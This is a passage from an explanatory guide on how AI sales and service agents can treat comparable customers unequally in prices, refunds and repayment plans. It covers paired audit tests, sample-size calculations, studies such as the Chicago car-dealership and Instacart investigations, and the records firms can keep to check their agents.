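expected cost = price + (chance of an event × what the customer pays if it happens)

If a contract has several such terms, the agent should add the cost of each to the price and subtract the value of any benefits. For example, if one chair in 20 breaks in its second year and a repair costs £80, a second year of warranty is worth 0.05 × £80, or £4.

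Suppose a broadband provider offers two contracts for installing a line. The first costs €100, plus a €20 fee if the customer cancels within a year. The second costs €104 and has no cancellation fee. The provider keeps the installation price even if the customer cancels, and the monthly charges are the same. Farah has a 10% chance of cancelling and Goran has a 40% chance.

| Contract | Farah's expected cost | Goran's expected cost |
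|---|---|---|
| €100, with a €20 cancellation fee | €102 | €108 |
| €104, with no fee | €104 | €104 |

Farah is better off with the first contract and Goran with the second. If both sign the first, they have identical terms, but Goran can expect to pay €6 more. The contracts cost the same on average for someone with a 20% chance of cancelling, because 20% of €20 is the €4 difference in price.

This method works less well when a term is worth different amounts to different people. Suppose two people each owe €1,200 without interest. One repays €100 a month for 12 months and the other €50 a month for 24. The slower plan leaves the debtor with more money in the meantime, which is worth about €63 today to someone who can borrow at 1% a month and about €149 to someone who can only borrow at 3%. *Debt Collection Negotiations with Large Language Models* (2025) deals with this by predicting how each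 agreement would change the debtor's assets and counting that alongside how much the creditor recovers.

### Asking whether either customer would swap

The other method is to ask whether either customer would prefer the other's contract. Economists call an arrangement envy-free if nobody would. Neither customer wants to swap if Farah has the first contract and Goran the second, but both want to if the provider assigns the contracts the other way round. The provider would then expect to take in €212 from the two of them instead of €206, so an agent that maximizes revenue has a reason to give each customer the contract they like less.

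This test doesn't require anyone to put a price on each term, but it can miss an overcharge. If the provider raised the price of the second contract to €107, Goran would still prefer it to the first, which costs him €108, so the test would miss that he was paying €3 more for the same thing. To catch this, the provider also has to compare its margins. If each cancellation costs it €10, it keeps about €101 from Farah and €100 from Goran at the original prices, before other costs. At €107, it would keep €103 from Goran.

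People may also misjudge how likely they are to cancel. If Goran thinks his chance is 10%, he will choose the first contract and be happy with it, but customers like him will pay €108 on average. A firm that applies the test should therefore use the actual cancellation rate of similar customers, and tell Goran that rate before he chooses.

### When a different product hides a different price

Firms can defend charging customers different prices by pointing out that the customers bought different things. Researchers at Visa use this defence for Bazaar, the benchmark they introduce in *Can LLM Agents Price Competitively?* In Bazaar, a language model plays a merchant competing with three simpler pricing programs for 24 simulated customers. In each round, the model offers every customer one of 125 versions of a product, at a price it chooses for that customer. It then learns which merchant won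 each sale, with what version and at what price, and updates its notes on what each customer seems to want.

The paper's ethics statement calls this arrangement "categorically different" from setting prices by traits such as race or income. It argues that customers pay different prices because they get different products, and that they can still buy from a rival. It compares the arrangement to software plans, where customers choose the tier that suits them.

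The argument holds for the part of a price gap that comes from the product. One version in Bazaar costs the model's merchant $77.50 to supply and another costs $76.75. Suppose one customer pays $84 for the first version and another pays $80 for the second. The difference in cost explains 75 cents of the $4 gap. The other $3.25 is extra margin, which the merchant charges because it thinks the first customer will pay it. This is personalized pricing, even if the merchant knows the customer only as a number.

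Margins are central to the benchmark. The model's goal is to maximize profit, and the ethics statement says the model decides what margin to attach to each offer. Across the models tested, total profit correlated with margin per sale at 0.99. Competition kept margins low, and the most profitable model made only $2.39 per sale on average, but competition does not protect a borrower in arrears.

The comparison with software plans is weaker because someone who thinks the premium plan is overpriced can take the basic one, while a Bazaar customer sees only one offer from each merchant. A menu can justify different prices only if comparable customers see the same options and can choose any of them at the listed price.

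Even a real menu of options can hide price differences that costs don't explain. A shop might hold back parcels for three days so that people in a hurry pay for "fast" delivery that costs it nothing extra. An agent can go further by inventing a new bundle in each chat. If it adds a £5 cushion to one customer's chair and raises the price by £50, no other customer has bought quite the same thing, but the firm still has to explain £45 of the difference. The firm can check for this by subtracting the cost of the extras from the price and by letting the customer refuse them.

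### How strictly a firm enforces its terms

A contract's cost also depends on whether the firm enforces it. Suppose Hana and Goran have the same contract, with the €20 fee, and each has a 40% chance of cancelling. If the agent waives the fee for three in four customers like Hana and one in four like Goran, Hana can expect to pay €102 and Goran €106.

Firms have a good reason to write strict terms and then relax them. A shop that requires receipts can refuse people who abuse its return policy and make exceptions for honest customers, but somebody has to decide who seems honest.

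In *Discriminatory Enforcement of Consumer Contracts*, Furth-Matzkin (2022) tested how shop staff make that decision. Nine Black and ten white students tried to return unworn clothing and accessories to 59 shops in downtown Chicago. Other members of the team had bought the items for $20 to $30 in cash. All the shops required a receipt for a refund, and none of the students had one. The students wore similar casual clothes, followed the same memorized script and asked for a manager if the clerk didn't offer a refund. They thought the study was about differences between shops' return policies. The table shows the results of 203 visits. A concession means a refund, store credit or an exchange.

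| Outcome | White testers | Black testers |
|---|---|---|
| Refund at the first request | 9% | 2% |
| Any concession at the first request | 74% | 59% |
| Any concession by the end of the visit | 85% | 62% |

The refund figures amount to only about ten refunds for white testers and two for Black testers, so the gap in concessions is stronger evidence. Complaining widened that gap. White testers were over 20 percentage points more likely to get to speak to a manager, and more likely to get a better offer after asking for one. An AI agent that decides when to pass a customer to a human could create the same kind of difference.

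Some Black testers reported afterwards that they thought race had affected how staff treated them. Furth-Matzkin notes that expecting such treatment may have changed how they behaved, though the visits were short and the first request gave them little opportunity to act differently. The study covers one city and human staff who could see the customers, so its percentages don't apply to AI agents. In interviews for the published version, *Racial Discrimination in Retailers’ Willingness to Accept Returns* (Furth-Matzkin, 2025), clerks' answers suggested that they associated race with social status and expected behaviour. A language model could make similar associations from a name or a way of writing.

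The stakes are higher with mortgages. Furth-Matzkin's *Banning Contractual Performance Discrimination* cites research by Manisha Padi on American borrowers who had fallen behind on their payments. Those in richer neighbourhoods were 3.3 percentage points more likely to avoid foreclosure, even after Padi accounted for credit scores and debts.

Furth-Matzkin calls such treatment a hidden form of price discrimination, because some customers pay the same price for worse service. A firm can deny some people what the contract promises them, or give others more than it promises. A customer denied a refund she is owed can point to the contract, but one who missed out on a favour usually doesn't know anyone else got it. US law bans racial discrimination in making and enforcing contracts, but courts have mostly applied the ban to making them, and it is uncertain whether it covers favours. Furth-Matzkin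 would let staff keep their discretion and have courts apply the ban to how staff use it. A firm with an AI agent can also put the grounds for waiving a fee in the agent's mandate, so they apply to everyone.

### Agents that decide refunds and repayment plans

Recent tests show how much models' choices of remedy can vary. *Same Facts, Different Remedy* (Priest, 2026) had models choose between no remedy, a remedy without money, and money for real complaints about American financial companies. Two language models first rewrote each complaint in 36 styles meant to suggest writers of different ages, places, education and social status, and were told to keep every fact. GPT-4o-mini, GPT-5-mini and Jev, a model that gives a probability for each remedy, then made the decisions.

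Complaints written in a style that suggested an older, college-educated or better-off writer got slightly more generous remedies. But in the main test, on 1,000 new complaints, the share that got money never differed between groups by more than half a percentage point. Individual decisions were much less stable, with two versions of the same complaint getting different decisions about money 2.6% to 6.3% of the time, depending on the system. That is a lot, given that the models had been told that only about 3% of past complaints ended in money. Some rewrites changed a relevant fact, but the inconsistency remained among those in which two other models found no such change.

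Priest also tried rewriting every complaint in one plain style before the decision. This cut GPT-4o-mini's education and social status gaps by about 90%, but it reversed two of Jev's gaps and did not make individual decisions more consistent. A firm could therefore remove nearly all the difference between groups and still refund only one of two customers with the same complaint. The models in this test read a single written complaint and had no profit at stake, so an agent that talks to customers and has a refund budget might be less consistent.

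A remedy can also involve more than money. *Can LLM Agents Resolve Service Failures?* (2026) distinguishes an apology or a sympathetic reply from a tangible remedy such as a refund. An agent that gives one customer an apology and another a refund for the same fault may leave both satisfied, so satisfaction scores are a poor test of equal treatment.

Repayment plans leave an agent even more discretion. In *Everyone is unique*, Yang, Tang and colleagues (2026) built simulated debtors from 1,000 real conversations at a financial technology company. The debtors differed in their finances, temper, way of speaking and understanding of the law. Sixteen models tried to agree repayment plans with them. GPT-4o succeeded with 89% of the debtors and DeepSeek-R1 with 52%. The plans were usually affordable, but most models conceded too much to get an agreement, for example by offering large discounts.

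An agent that makes concessions to get agreement will probably give more to debtors who resist than to those who cooperate. Resistance does not always signal hardship. One real debtor told the collector to go ahead and sue, apparently without understanding what that would mean. The main results average over all debtors, so they do not show how much outcomes would differ between two people with the same debts and income. Yang and colleagues also trained a collection agent, rewarding it for deals that favoured the creditor and for conversations that another model judged respectful and clear. Neither reward gives the agent a reason to offer comparable debtors the same plan.

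### Tailoring terms to the person on purpose

Some legal scholars think different people should get different terms. In *Personalized law*, Ben-Shahar and Porat propose using personal data to tailor legal rules to each individual. The most vulnerable consumers and employees would get stronger protection, and skilled doctors would be held to higher standards. The main argument is that a uniform rule gives some people too little protection and others more than they need. University of Chicago Law School's *What If We Each Had Our Own Laws?* (2022) gives the example of a $100 parking fine, which hurts a poor driver more than a rich one. For contracts, a first-time borrower might get two weeks to withdraw from a loan and an experienced one three days.

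Uniform protection also makes some customers pay for others. Suppose the law gave every broadband customer free cancellation, and each cancellation cost the provider €10. Farah's right would cost the provider €1 on average and Goran's €4, but a single price would charge each of them €2.50 for it. Whether that is fair depends on why people like Goran cancel. They may have unstable incomes, or they may be good at finding better deals. A personalized right could direct the subsidy to people who need it. But if the provider could also charge each customer the cost of their own protection, vulnerable customers would pay for their extra rights themselves.

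Eidenmueller (2022), in *Why Personalized Law?*, replies that precision distracts from the question of what the rules are for. He thinks that the best justification for personalized law is that it maximizes total welfare, but that a state that pursued this without limits would become totalitarian. He would rather states regulate the "wild" personalization that powerful private firms already practise.

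In *Tailoring ex Machina* (2022), Klass objects that giving people individual commands without explaining why they differ threatens the rule of law and makes abuses harder to detect. Lawmakers would also have to decide on their goals and how to weigh them before handing the work to programmers, although people often revise their goals as they see what pursuing them involves. Mayson warns that rules based on big data would probably affect racial groups differently, and that people might lose the shared experience of following the same rules. *The Political Economy of Personalized Law* (2024) adds that uniform rules protect minorities, because people with the same rights can notice violations and campaign together.

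The objections about detection and explanation apply at least as strongly to a firm's agent, because customers deal with it one at a time. The argument for precision is weaker for such an agent, because Ben-Shahar and Porat assume lawmakers who want to protect people, while the agent works for the firm. Data that identify a borrower who needs two weeks to reconsider can also identify one who won't notice that she has only three days. A firm that wants to help vulnerable customers could give everyone the same minimum rights and add to them only on published grounds, such as taking out a first loan. The agent would then never have to guess who is vulnerable.

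## Testing an agent from outside with matched customers

A regulator, journalist or consumer group can check whether an AI agent treats comparable customers alike by running a paired test, which sends matched customers who differ in one trait to the same seller and compares the results. Samad and colleagues describe how enforcers of the US Fair Housing Act have long used this method, sending buyers of different races but similar backgrounds and needs to see whether estate agents recommend them similar homes. The classic paired test of haggling took place in car showrooms.

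### Bargaining for new cars in Chicago

In *Race and Gender Discrimination in Bargaining for a New Car*, Ayres and Siegelman (1995) sent 38 testers to 153 randomly chosen dealerships around Chicago. Two testers visited each dealership, usually a few days apart. One was a white man and the other was a white woman, a Black woman or a Black man. Both bargained for the same model of car, and the order of their visits was random.

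The testers were all 28 to 32 years old, had three or four years of education after high school and, in the researchers' judgement, were about average in attractiveness. They wore similar clothes and arrived in similar rented cars. They told the dealer that they could arrange their own loan, which removed the risk of default as a reason for a higher price. They trained for two days. Nobody told them that the study was about discrimination or that a second tester would visit the same dealer.

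Each tester waited for the dealer's opening offer and, five minutes later, offered what the researchers thought the car had cost the dealer. At some dealerships the tester then split the difference, making each new offer halfway between the two sides' last offers. At others, the tester closed 20% of the gap to the sticker price each time, whatever the dealer did. Suppose a tester first offers $10,000 for a car with a sticker price of $13,000, and the dealer comes down to $12,000. The tester's next offer would be $11,000 if splitting the difference, or $10,600 if closing 20% of the gap. The test ended without a purchase when the dealer tried to accept an offer or refused to continue.

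| Tester | Tests | Dealer's profit at opening offer | Dealer's profit at final offer | Extra profit compared with white men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White men | 153 | $1,019 | $564 | |
| White women | 53 | $1,127 | $657 | $92 |
| Black women | 60 | $1,337 | $975 | $411 |
| Black men | 40 | $1,954 | $1,665 | $1,101 |

The gaps for Black men and women were statistically significant, but the one for white women could be due to chance. White men gained the most from bargaining. Dealers gave up 45% of their opening profit to them and 15% to Black men, although the differences in concessions could also be due to chance. White men got the better final offer in only two-thirds of the pairs, so a single pair of visits would have been weak evidence.

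Ayres and Siegelman concluded that no single theory of why the gaps arose had strong support. Dealers opened at the full sticker price with 9% of the white men and 29% of the other testers. They were also more than two and a half times as likely to ask the other testers how they had got to the dealership. Both facts suggest that dealers were guessing who knew that the price was negotiable and who could easily shop elsewhere. Black testers did no better with Black salesmen or at minority-owned dealerships, which counts against simple dislike as the cause, but testers heard hostile remarks about race or sex in about 4% of the tests.

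Only five Black men made all 40 of their group's visits, so one man's manner could have affected the result. The researchers found little sign that it did, but they could not test for differences in manner that correlated with race or sex. The groups also ranked differently in an earlier, smaller test. *Further Evidence of Discrimination* (Ayres, 1995) recounts that dealers in that test asked Black women for more than three times the mark-up they asked of white men, and Black men for more than twice.

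In *Consumer Information and Price Discrimination*, Scott Morton, Zettelmeyer and Silva-Risso used records of actual car sales and found that Black and Hispanic customers who bought offline paid about 2% more than others. Differences in income, education and the difficulty of shopping around explained 65% of that premium. This doesn't contradict the showroom tests, which show how a seller treats people who behave identically, whereas sales records also reflect where people shop and how they haggle. Ayres and Siegelman warned that the gap among ordinary buyers could be larger or smaller than the one they found.

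### The Instacart investigation

In September 2025, the progressive advocacy group Groundwork Collaborative, the consumer organization Consumer Reports and the non-profit news outlet More Perfect Union tested prices on Instacart, the US grocery-delivery company. They recruited 437 volunteers for five tests at Safeway and Target stores in Seattle; Washington, D.C.; Saint Paul, Minnesota; and North Canton, Ohio.

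In four of the tests, the volunteers joined a video call, chose the same store, put the same 18 to 20 items in their carts and sent screenshots of the prices. In the fifth, they did this in a conference room in Washington. Many screenshots were incomplete or showed the wrong product, so the analysis covers 193 people.

Shoppers saw different prices at the same time for 74% of the items. The highest price for these items was on average 13% above the lowest, and the largest gap was 23%. One Washington Safeway had five prices for a dozen eggs, from $3.99 to $4.79. Whole baskets varied by about 7%. Most shoppers fell into groups whose members saw identical prices for every item, and the Saint Paul Target had seven such groups.

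The investigation showed that Instacart was showing people different prices for the same items. Everyone checked the same store at the same time, so changes in supply or demand can't explain the differences. The location of a shopper's phone probably wasn't the cause either, because the 14 people in the conference room got results similar to everyone else's.

Groundwork Collaborative's Instacart study could not show which kinds of customers paid more, because its volunteers were not matched to differ in only one trait, but varied in age, income, shopping habits and much else. Groundwork Collaborative looked for links between prices and age, race, sex, income and previous use of Instacart, and found none that was statistically significant. But the volunteers were not typical of American shoppers, and 193 people spread over five tests were too few to reveal a small difference.

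The reason for the differences also remained uncertain. Instacart told the investigators that it assigned customers to price tests at random, by product category and location, without using personal or demographic data. The results fit that statement, but they would also fit a system that sorted shoppers by something the investigators didn't measure. *Same Cart Different Price* (Gardner and Gedye, 2026) points out that patents belonging to Instacart and its pricing subsidiary, Eversight, mention purchase history, age, gender and income. Instacart said the patents used overly broad language to keep its options open. A patent shows what a company has considered doing, so it can't establish what this system did.

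A paired test could have helped show whether Instacart based prices on shopping history. The investigators could have opened a few hundred new accounts, bought premium brands with half of them and cheap brands with the other half, and then compared the prices each half saw for the same items. If Instacart ignored shopping history, each price would have appeared about equally often in both halves.

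Some of the investigators' other conclusions depend on facts they didn't have. They estimated that the differences could cost a household $1,200 a year, but this assumes the household keeps getting the more expensive basket. If Instacart often reassigned shoppers at random, much of the difference would average out. They also contrasted Instacart's claim that most customers see the standard price with their finding that 92% of shoppers at one Seattle store saw a basket total above the lowest, but both can be true. At that store, 62% of shoppers saw crackers at $4.89 and 8% saw them at $3.99. If $4.89 was the standard price, most shoppers saw it and the rest saw a discount.

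On December 22, 2025, Instacart ended all tests of item prices and promised that two families shopping for the same items at the same time from the same store would see the same prices. It had offered the tests to retailers since 2023, according to Fortune's *Instacart ends a program that tested how much shoppers would pay* (2025). Consumer Reports' *Instacart Stops Pricing Tests on Its Platform Amid Outrage From Customers* adds that retailers and brands may still test promotions and discounts on the platform, so two shoppers can still pay different amounts.

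### Running a paired test on an AI agent

Instacart's shoppers could not haggle, so the investigators only had to make sure everyone looked at the same product. To test an agent that bargains, investigators also have to control what the customers say. Suppose a consumer group wants to know whether a broadband provider's agent charges older people more.

The group starts with one customer profile that fixes the plan, address, payment method and anything else that could affect the cost of serving the customer. It makes two copies that differ only in the date of birth, so one customer is 35 and the other is 70. If the older customer also lived on another street, the group couldn't tell whether age or address had changed the price.

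As in the proposed test with Claire and Latoya, both customers then follow the same script. They refuse the first price and offer €38, €40 and €42 in turn. The script needs standard answers to questions the agent is likely to ask, and a rule for when to stop.

Both conversations should start at the same time, because the provider may change the agent's instructions overnight. Both should also use new accounts, because the agent may remember a previous customer. In the car study, dealers quoted the first tester in each pair about $200 more than the second. That may have been chance, but it shows why the order should be random if the conversations can't be simultaneous.

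Finally, the group repeats the paired test many times and compares the final terms, including fees and contract length. It should also record opening offers, which are the cleanest evidence of how the agent treats each customer because the customer has said very little by then. The final terms, though, are closer to what a real customer would get.

An agreed price may be higher than the lowest price the agent would take. If the agent refuses €38 and accepts €40, it might also have accepted €39. The same problem probably made the gaps in the car study look too small. Dealers tried to accept an offer in 26% of the white men's tests and 15% of the others, and some of those dealers might have gone lower. Smaller steps between offers reduce the error.

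### What changes with a language model

A language model can give the same customer different prices on two occasions, even at a temperature of zero. *The Dice Roll Method* (2026), a guide to auditing the brands that models recommend, cites research showing that answers still vary because of how the hardware handles the arithmetic. An outside tester usually can't change the temperature anyway.

The group therefore needs to know how much the agent's outcomes vary when nothing about the customer changes (its noise floor). It can measure this by sending the 35-year-old several times. *Beyond Leaderboards* (2026) shows how noise can look like a real difference. A model that graded answers gave average scores of 0.49 and 0.41 to two databases that had supplied identical material. An earlier comparison, based on only six cases, had found a larger gap, 0.83 against 0.52, which the paper now attributes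 to noise.

Harmless changes in wording can also affect the outcome. *Noise Floor Audit for Agent Benchmarks* (2026) measures how much agents' results change when a prompt is reworded but keeps its meaning. The consumer group could do the same by having otherwise identical customers open with "Hi" or "Hello". If the greeting changes the price as much as the customer's age does, the age gap is not good evidence of discrimination.

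Early turns in a conversation affect later ones. For example, the agent might happen to ask one customer when she needs the connection, get the scripted answer "next week", and then hold out for a higher price. The group therefore has to count a whole conversation as one observation. It also shouldn't discard conversations that went in an unexpected direction. If the agent asks older customers about deadlines more often, that question is part of how it treats them.

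A script may also miss offers that a real customer might accept. If the agent offers €41 in return for a two-year contract, the script goes on to its next number. A script that splits the difference responds to the agent's prices, but it can also magnify unequal treatment, because a customer who hears a higher price then makes a higher counteroffer. Running both kinds of script shows whether the choice affects the result. In the car study, it made little difference.

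A second AI agent could play the customer and respond to anything, but then the results would also depend on that agent's model and prompt, as they did in Liang and Xu's negotiations. The group should use the same model and prompt for both customers and hide their ages from the model. Otherwise the model might bargain differently for a 70-year-old, and the group would be measuring its own agent's bias.

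### How many conversations a test needs

The more prices vary by chance, and the smaller the gap the group wants to detect, the more conversations it needs. A common rule gives the number for each version of the customer:

n = 16 × s² / d²

Here s is the standard deviation of the prices, a measure of how far they typically fall from their average, and d is the smallest gap worth detecting. With this many conversations, the group has an 80% chance of detecting a real gap of that size. If there is no gap, it has a 5% chance of a false alarm.

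The 16 comes from the uncertainty in comparing two averages. With n conversations each, the difference between the averages has a standard error of s√(2/n). To meet both of those targets, d must be about 2.8 times the standard error:

d = 2.8 × s × √(2/n)

Solving for n gives 15.7 × s²/d², which rounds to 16.

If prices have a standard deviation of €8 and the group wants to detect a gap of €2, it needs 16 × 64 / 4 = 256 conversations for each age, or 512 in all. The table gives the number for each version of the customer.

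| Smallest gap to detect | Standard deviation of €4 | Standard deviation of €8 |
|---|---|---|
| €4 | 16 | 64 |
| €2 | 64 | 256 |
| €1 | 256 | 1,024 |

Detecting a gap half as large requires four times as many conversations. This is one reason advice audits can detect smaller differences than most bargaining tests. Born and colleagues could send tens of thousands of separate questions, while a bargaining test needs a whole conversation for each observation.

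The rule also helps interpret the car study. Final profits from white men and white women had a combined standard deviation of about $600, so detecting a $92 gap would take nearly 700 tests of each group. The study had only 53 tests with white women, too few to tell whether dealers treated them slightly worse than white men or the same. Detecting the $1,101 gap for Black men would take only about a dozen tests of each group, and the study had 40 with Black men.

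Matched pairs can reduce the number needed. If the two prices in a pair tend to rise and fall together, for example because the firm changes its discounts from day to day, the group can subtract one from the other and remove that shared variation. The rule becomes

n = 16 × (1 − ρ) × s² / d²

where ρ is the correlation between the two prices. At a correlation of 0.5, 128 pairs are enough instead of 256. But if most of the variation comes from the model's own randomness, the correlation is close to zero and pairing saves almost nothing.

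Comparing two groups' averages can detect much smaller gaps than checking whether their ranges overlap, with the same number of runs. *Beyond Leaderboards* tested a cautious rule based on ranges and found that, with five runs per group, the gap had to be 5.8 standard deviations to have an 80% chance of being detected. Comparing averages would need a gap of about two standard deviations.

Testing many traits makes false alarms more likely. If the agent treats everyone alike and the group tests 20 unrelated traits at the 5% significance level, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. The group should either require stronger evidence for each trait or retest any surprising result with new conversations.

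### AgentFairBench and the problem of comparing six groups

*AgentFairBench* contains 7,909 decisions collected in June and August 2026 from Anthropic's Claude Haiku, Sonnet and Fable and from Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model. The models read invented profiles and decided whether to advance a job applicant, approve a loan or give a patient urgent attention. They also gave each applicant a score out of 100, each borrower one of five interest-rate tiers and each patient one of five urgency levels.

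Every profile came in six versions, with names suggesting a white, Black or Hispanic man or woman. Some prompts required an immediate decision, while others had the model reason first, imagine a debate between two reviewers or state whether to request more information. The model gave each decision in a single reply, so the benchmark includes no bargaining, and the closest outcome to a price is the interest-rate tier.

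The researchers measured disparity as the range between the highest and lowest of the six scores for each profile. In an early draft, they compared the average range with the average difference between two runs of an identical prompt. The average range was about 2.4 times as large, which they took as evidence of substantial disparity.

But six numbers usually spread further apart than two, even when nothing distinguishes the groups. If an agent's prices have a standard deviation of €8, two conversations with identical customers will differ by about €9 on average, while the highest and lowest prices from six will be about €20 apart. For noise that follows a normal distribution, the inflation is

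(average range of six) / (average difference of two) = 2.534s / 1.128s ≈ 2.25

So almost all of the apparent disparity came from the comparison itself. The inflation is 1.5 with three groups and 2.73 with ten, so an audit that compares customers from ten neighbourhoods could overstate the disparity even more.

The corrected method compares the range across six groups with the range that six identical prompts would produce, which the researchers estimated from repeated runs. Under the faulty method, the range appeared to exceed the noise in 32 of 40 combinations of model, task and prompt. After the correction, it did so in 10, mostly because the model's answers varied so little between runs that there was almost no noise.

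A range can still miss a small gap that always favours the same group. The researchers therefore also shuffled the six group labels within each profile 10,000 times and counted how often the shuffled groups' average scores were as far apart as the real ones. If names make no difference, every arrangement of the labels is equally likely. After allowing for the number of tests, the researchers found a gap that chance would rarely produce in four of the 34 combinations in their main analysis, all of them in hiring.

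These effects were small. The highest- and lowest-scoring groups differed by 1.4 to 2.7 points on the 100-point scale, and the variation between groups was 0.16 to 0.31 times the standard deviation of the noise. White men's names scored lowest in all four cases, which fits the hiring tests by Karvonen and Marks. In one of those tests, Sonnet advanced 50% of applicants with white men's names and 65% with Black women's names. But the shuffling test doesn't prove which group does worst, and names can suggest social class as well as race.

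AgentFairBench found no significant differences in lending or triage. Its lending test of Haiku had a 92% chance of detecting a gap of 0.8 standard deviations, but only a 48% chance of detecting a gap of 0.5. The paper recommends 36 profiles with three runs each, which would detect the 0.5 gap 97% of the time. Detecting a price gap of 0.31 standard deviations between two kinds of customer would take about 170 conversations with each, and a gap of 0.16 would take 625. AgentFairBench shows that a test of a few dozen conversations could easily miss such gaps, but it gives no evidence on whether they exist when customers haggle.

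### Finding disparities with fewer queries

A consumer group doesn't know in advance which products or customers to test, and running 512 conversations for every possibility would soon become expensive. Hartmann, Pohlmann and colleagues (2026), in *Audit Me If You Can*, developed a method that chooses the most informative queries. They used it to estimate how much a model's accuracy at ranking texts, such as scoring abusive comments above harmless ones, differs depending on which group the texts are about.

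The auditor starts with a large pool of texts and sends a few to the model. The auditor then trains two small models to imitate the answers, one with the largest gap between groups that those answers allow and the other with the smallest. The true gap probably lies between these two estimates. The auditor next sends the model the texts on which the two small models disagree most, retrains both small models with the new answers, and repeats this until the estimates are close.

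| Model under test | Queries with this method | Queries with ordinary balanced sampling |
|---|---|---|
| Comment classifier with a deliberate bias | 144 | 5,956 |
| GPT-4.1-mini, judging occupations from biographies | 340 | 1,748 |

These are the average numbers of queries needed to bring the error below 0.02, on a scale where 1 is a perfect ranking. The method reduced the number of queries about 41-fold for the classifier, whose bias the researchers had created, but only about fivefold for the commercial model. With an error limit of 0.05, it needed 148 queries for GPT-4.1-mini, compared with 212 for ordinary sampling. Repeatedly training the small models also takes a lot of computing, which may be a problem for the journalists and campaigners the method is meant to help.

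The method doesn't transfer directly to haggling because it relies on texts with known correct answers and a score for each one. A negotiated price has no correct answer and varies from one conversation to the next. Concentrating on the most informative cases could still help.

Suppose the consumer group wants to test 20 traits. Fully testing all 20 would take 10,240 conversations. Instead, the group could hold 64 conversations with each version of the customer for each trait, then fully test the three traits with the largest gaps, for a total of 4,096. If only one trait matters and it changes the price by €4, it would be among those three about nine times in ten. If it changes the price by €2, it would be among them only about half the time. The full tests must use new conversations, because the largest gaps in the first round are partly luck.

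### What an outsider can't see

Even a large paired test shows little about how an agent treats customers with long histories, because a new test account has no past purchases, complaints or late payments for the agent to use. The consumer group could build a history for each account, but that might take years. It could instead recruit real customers, as the Instacart investigators did, but those customers would not match.

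Outside tests can also miss individual offers. A firm may email a discount to one customer it expects to leave and send nothing to another. Testers who ask the agent for a price at the same moment wouldn't see that email. Instacart told the investigators that brands advertising on its platform may use data on shoppers' behaviour to decide on discounts, so shoppers could still get personalized promotions even though Instacart assigned item prices at random.

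Rare cases are even harder to find. If an agent makes a serious mistake with one customer in 1,000, there is a 60% chance that the mistake won't appear in a test of 512 conversations. It may also depend on an unusual combination, such as a recent bereavement and an unpaid bill, that no tester thinks to put in a script. The firm has a better chance of finding these cases because it can search its records for them and replay the logged conversations with one detail changed.

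## Checking an agent from its own records

A firm's records can reveal what outside tests miss, but only if they contain enough detail. A broadband provider that kept only final prices could see that Dev pays €6 a month more than Ana for the same plan, but it couldn't find out why.

### What the firm has to log

| What to log | Dev's entry | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | His messages, his €30 cost to serve and everything else the agent could see about him | Nobody can tell whether the agent used his postcode |
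| Mandate | The version in force that day | An auditor may judge the deal by later rules |
| Model and prompt | The exact version of each, and settings such as temperature | The firm can't run the conversation again |
| Every offer | €55, €51 and €48, with his replies | Offers he refused leave no trace |
| Final terms | €48 a month for a year, with a €20 cancellation fee | Equal prices can hide unequal fees |
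| Permitted reason | €7 off for asking | The firm can make up a reason later |

The log should also cover people who left without a deal and people who never got the chance to haggle. At Industry West, for example, a log of only completed sales would leave out most of the bot's bargaining.

The agent should have to choose a permitted reason before it sends a lower price, and separate software should block any discount without one. Even then, the recorded reason may not be what caused the discount.

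A firm that rents its model from a developer can no longer replay conversations once the developer retires that model. It should therefore run its checks every few months, and after each change of model or prompt, without waiting for a complaint. Chat logs contain details of customers' deadlines, illnesses and budgets, so the firm has to keep the logs away from the agent that sets the customer's next price.

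Some firms already have to keep some of these records. Colorado requires insurers to keep an inventory of their outside data sources and the models that use them, document how they test those models, and monitor changes in the models' performance, according to the trade magazine Actuarial Review. Freddie Mac and Fannie Mae, which buy and guarantee American mortgages, told lenders in December 2025 and April 2026 to document and oversee their AI systems (Agarwal, Wilson and colleagues, *Hidden in the Reasons*, 2026). The law firm Morgan Lewis recommends that firms that personalize prices keep records, test their systems, handle complaints and make clear who is responsible for bought-in tools (*FTC Proposes Enforcement Policy on Personalized Pricing, Seeks Public Comment*, 2026).

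### Comparing each deal with the written rules

The simplest check is to compare each logged deal with the terms allowed by the mandate in force at the time. Any deal outside those terms is a deviation. This needs no statistics, so software can check every deal, including the one in 1,000 that an outside test would probably miss.

Suppose the broadband provider's mandate starts from a list price of €55, adds any extra cost of serving the customer, and allows a discount of up to €13 for anyone who asks. All four customers' prices comply. Ben didn't ask, so he pays €55. Chloe costs €4 more to serve and got the full discount, so she pays 55 + 4 − 13 = €46. Ana got €13 off and Dev got €7, and the mandate allows both. But if the mandate gives exactly €13 to everyone who asks, Dev's price is €6 too high and the software will flag it. Firms therefore have a reason to keep their mandates vague, because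 almost any price complies with a vague one.

An agent can also follow its rules and still treat people badly. ProCollect's voice agent may have obeyed every instruction when it pursued a man who owed nothing, because the mistake was in his file. An agent that obeys a rule to charge more in certain neighbourhoods would also pass a check of whether it followed its rules. But when a manager cuts a bereaved customer's bill, the records show a departure from the rules that nobody would want to correct, so the log needs a way to record approved exceptions.

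### Predicting terms from the permitted reasons

When the mandate leaves the agent some discretion, the firm can use statistics to predict each customer's terms from the permitted reasons and then examine what remains. For the broadband plan, the formula could be

pᵢ = a + b × costᵢ − d × askedᵢ + uᵢ

Here pᵢ is customer i's price, and askedᵢ is 1 if the customer asked for a discount and 0 if not. The firm chooses a, b and d to fit the prices as closely as possible, and uᵢ is the part of the price the formula doesn't explain. The firm compares the average uᵢ between groups, such as men and women, and then looks for individuals who pay much more than the formula predicts.

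A gap between groups counts as a deviation if it is too large to be chance and large enough to matter. A firm that makes many deals will always find some large differences between individuals. If prices are normally distributed around the predicted price, about 135 of 100,000 customers will pay at least three standard deviations more than predicted just by chance. The firm should still review those customers' deals, because chance is a poor reason for a higher price.

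The result depends heavily on which reasons the firm includes in the formula. If it leaves out a real cost, differences due to that cost look suspicious. Including last year's price hides any past unfairness built into that price.

Fitting the formula to the firm's own prices can also hide a gap between groups. Suppose customers in one group cost €30 to serve and pay €42, while those in another cost €34 and pay €48. The best-fitting formula adds €1.50 to the price for every extra euro of cost, which accounts for the whole €6 difference in price. If the firm instead decides in advance that each extra euro of cost justifies one extra euro in price, €2 of that difference remains unexplained.

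### Mortgage rates as a worked case

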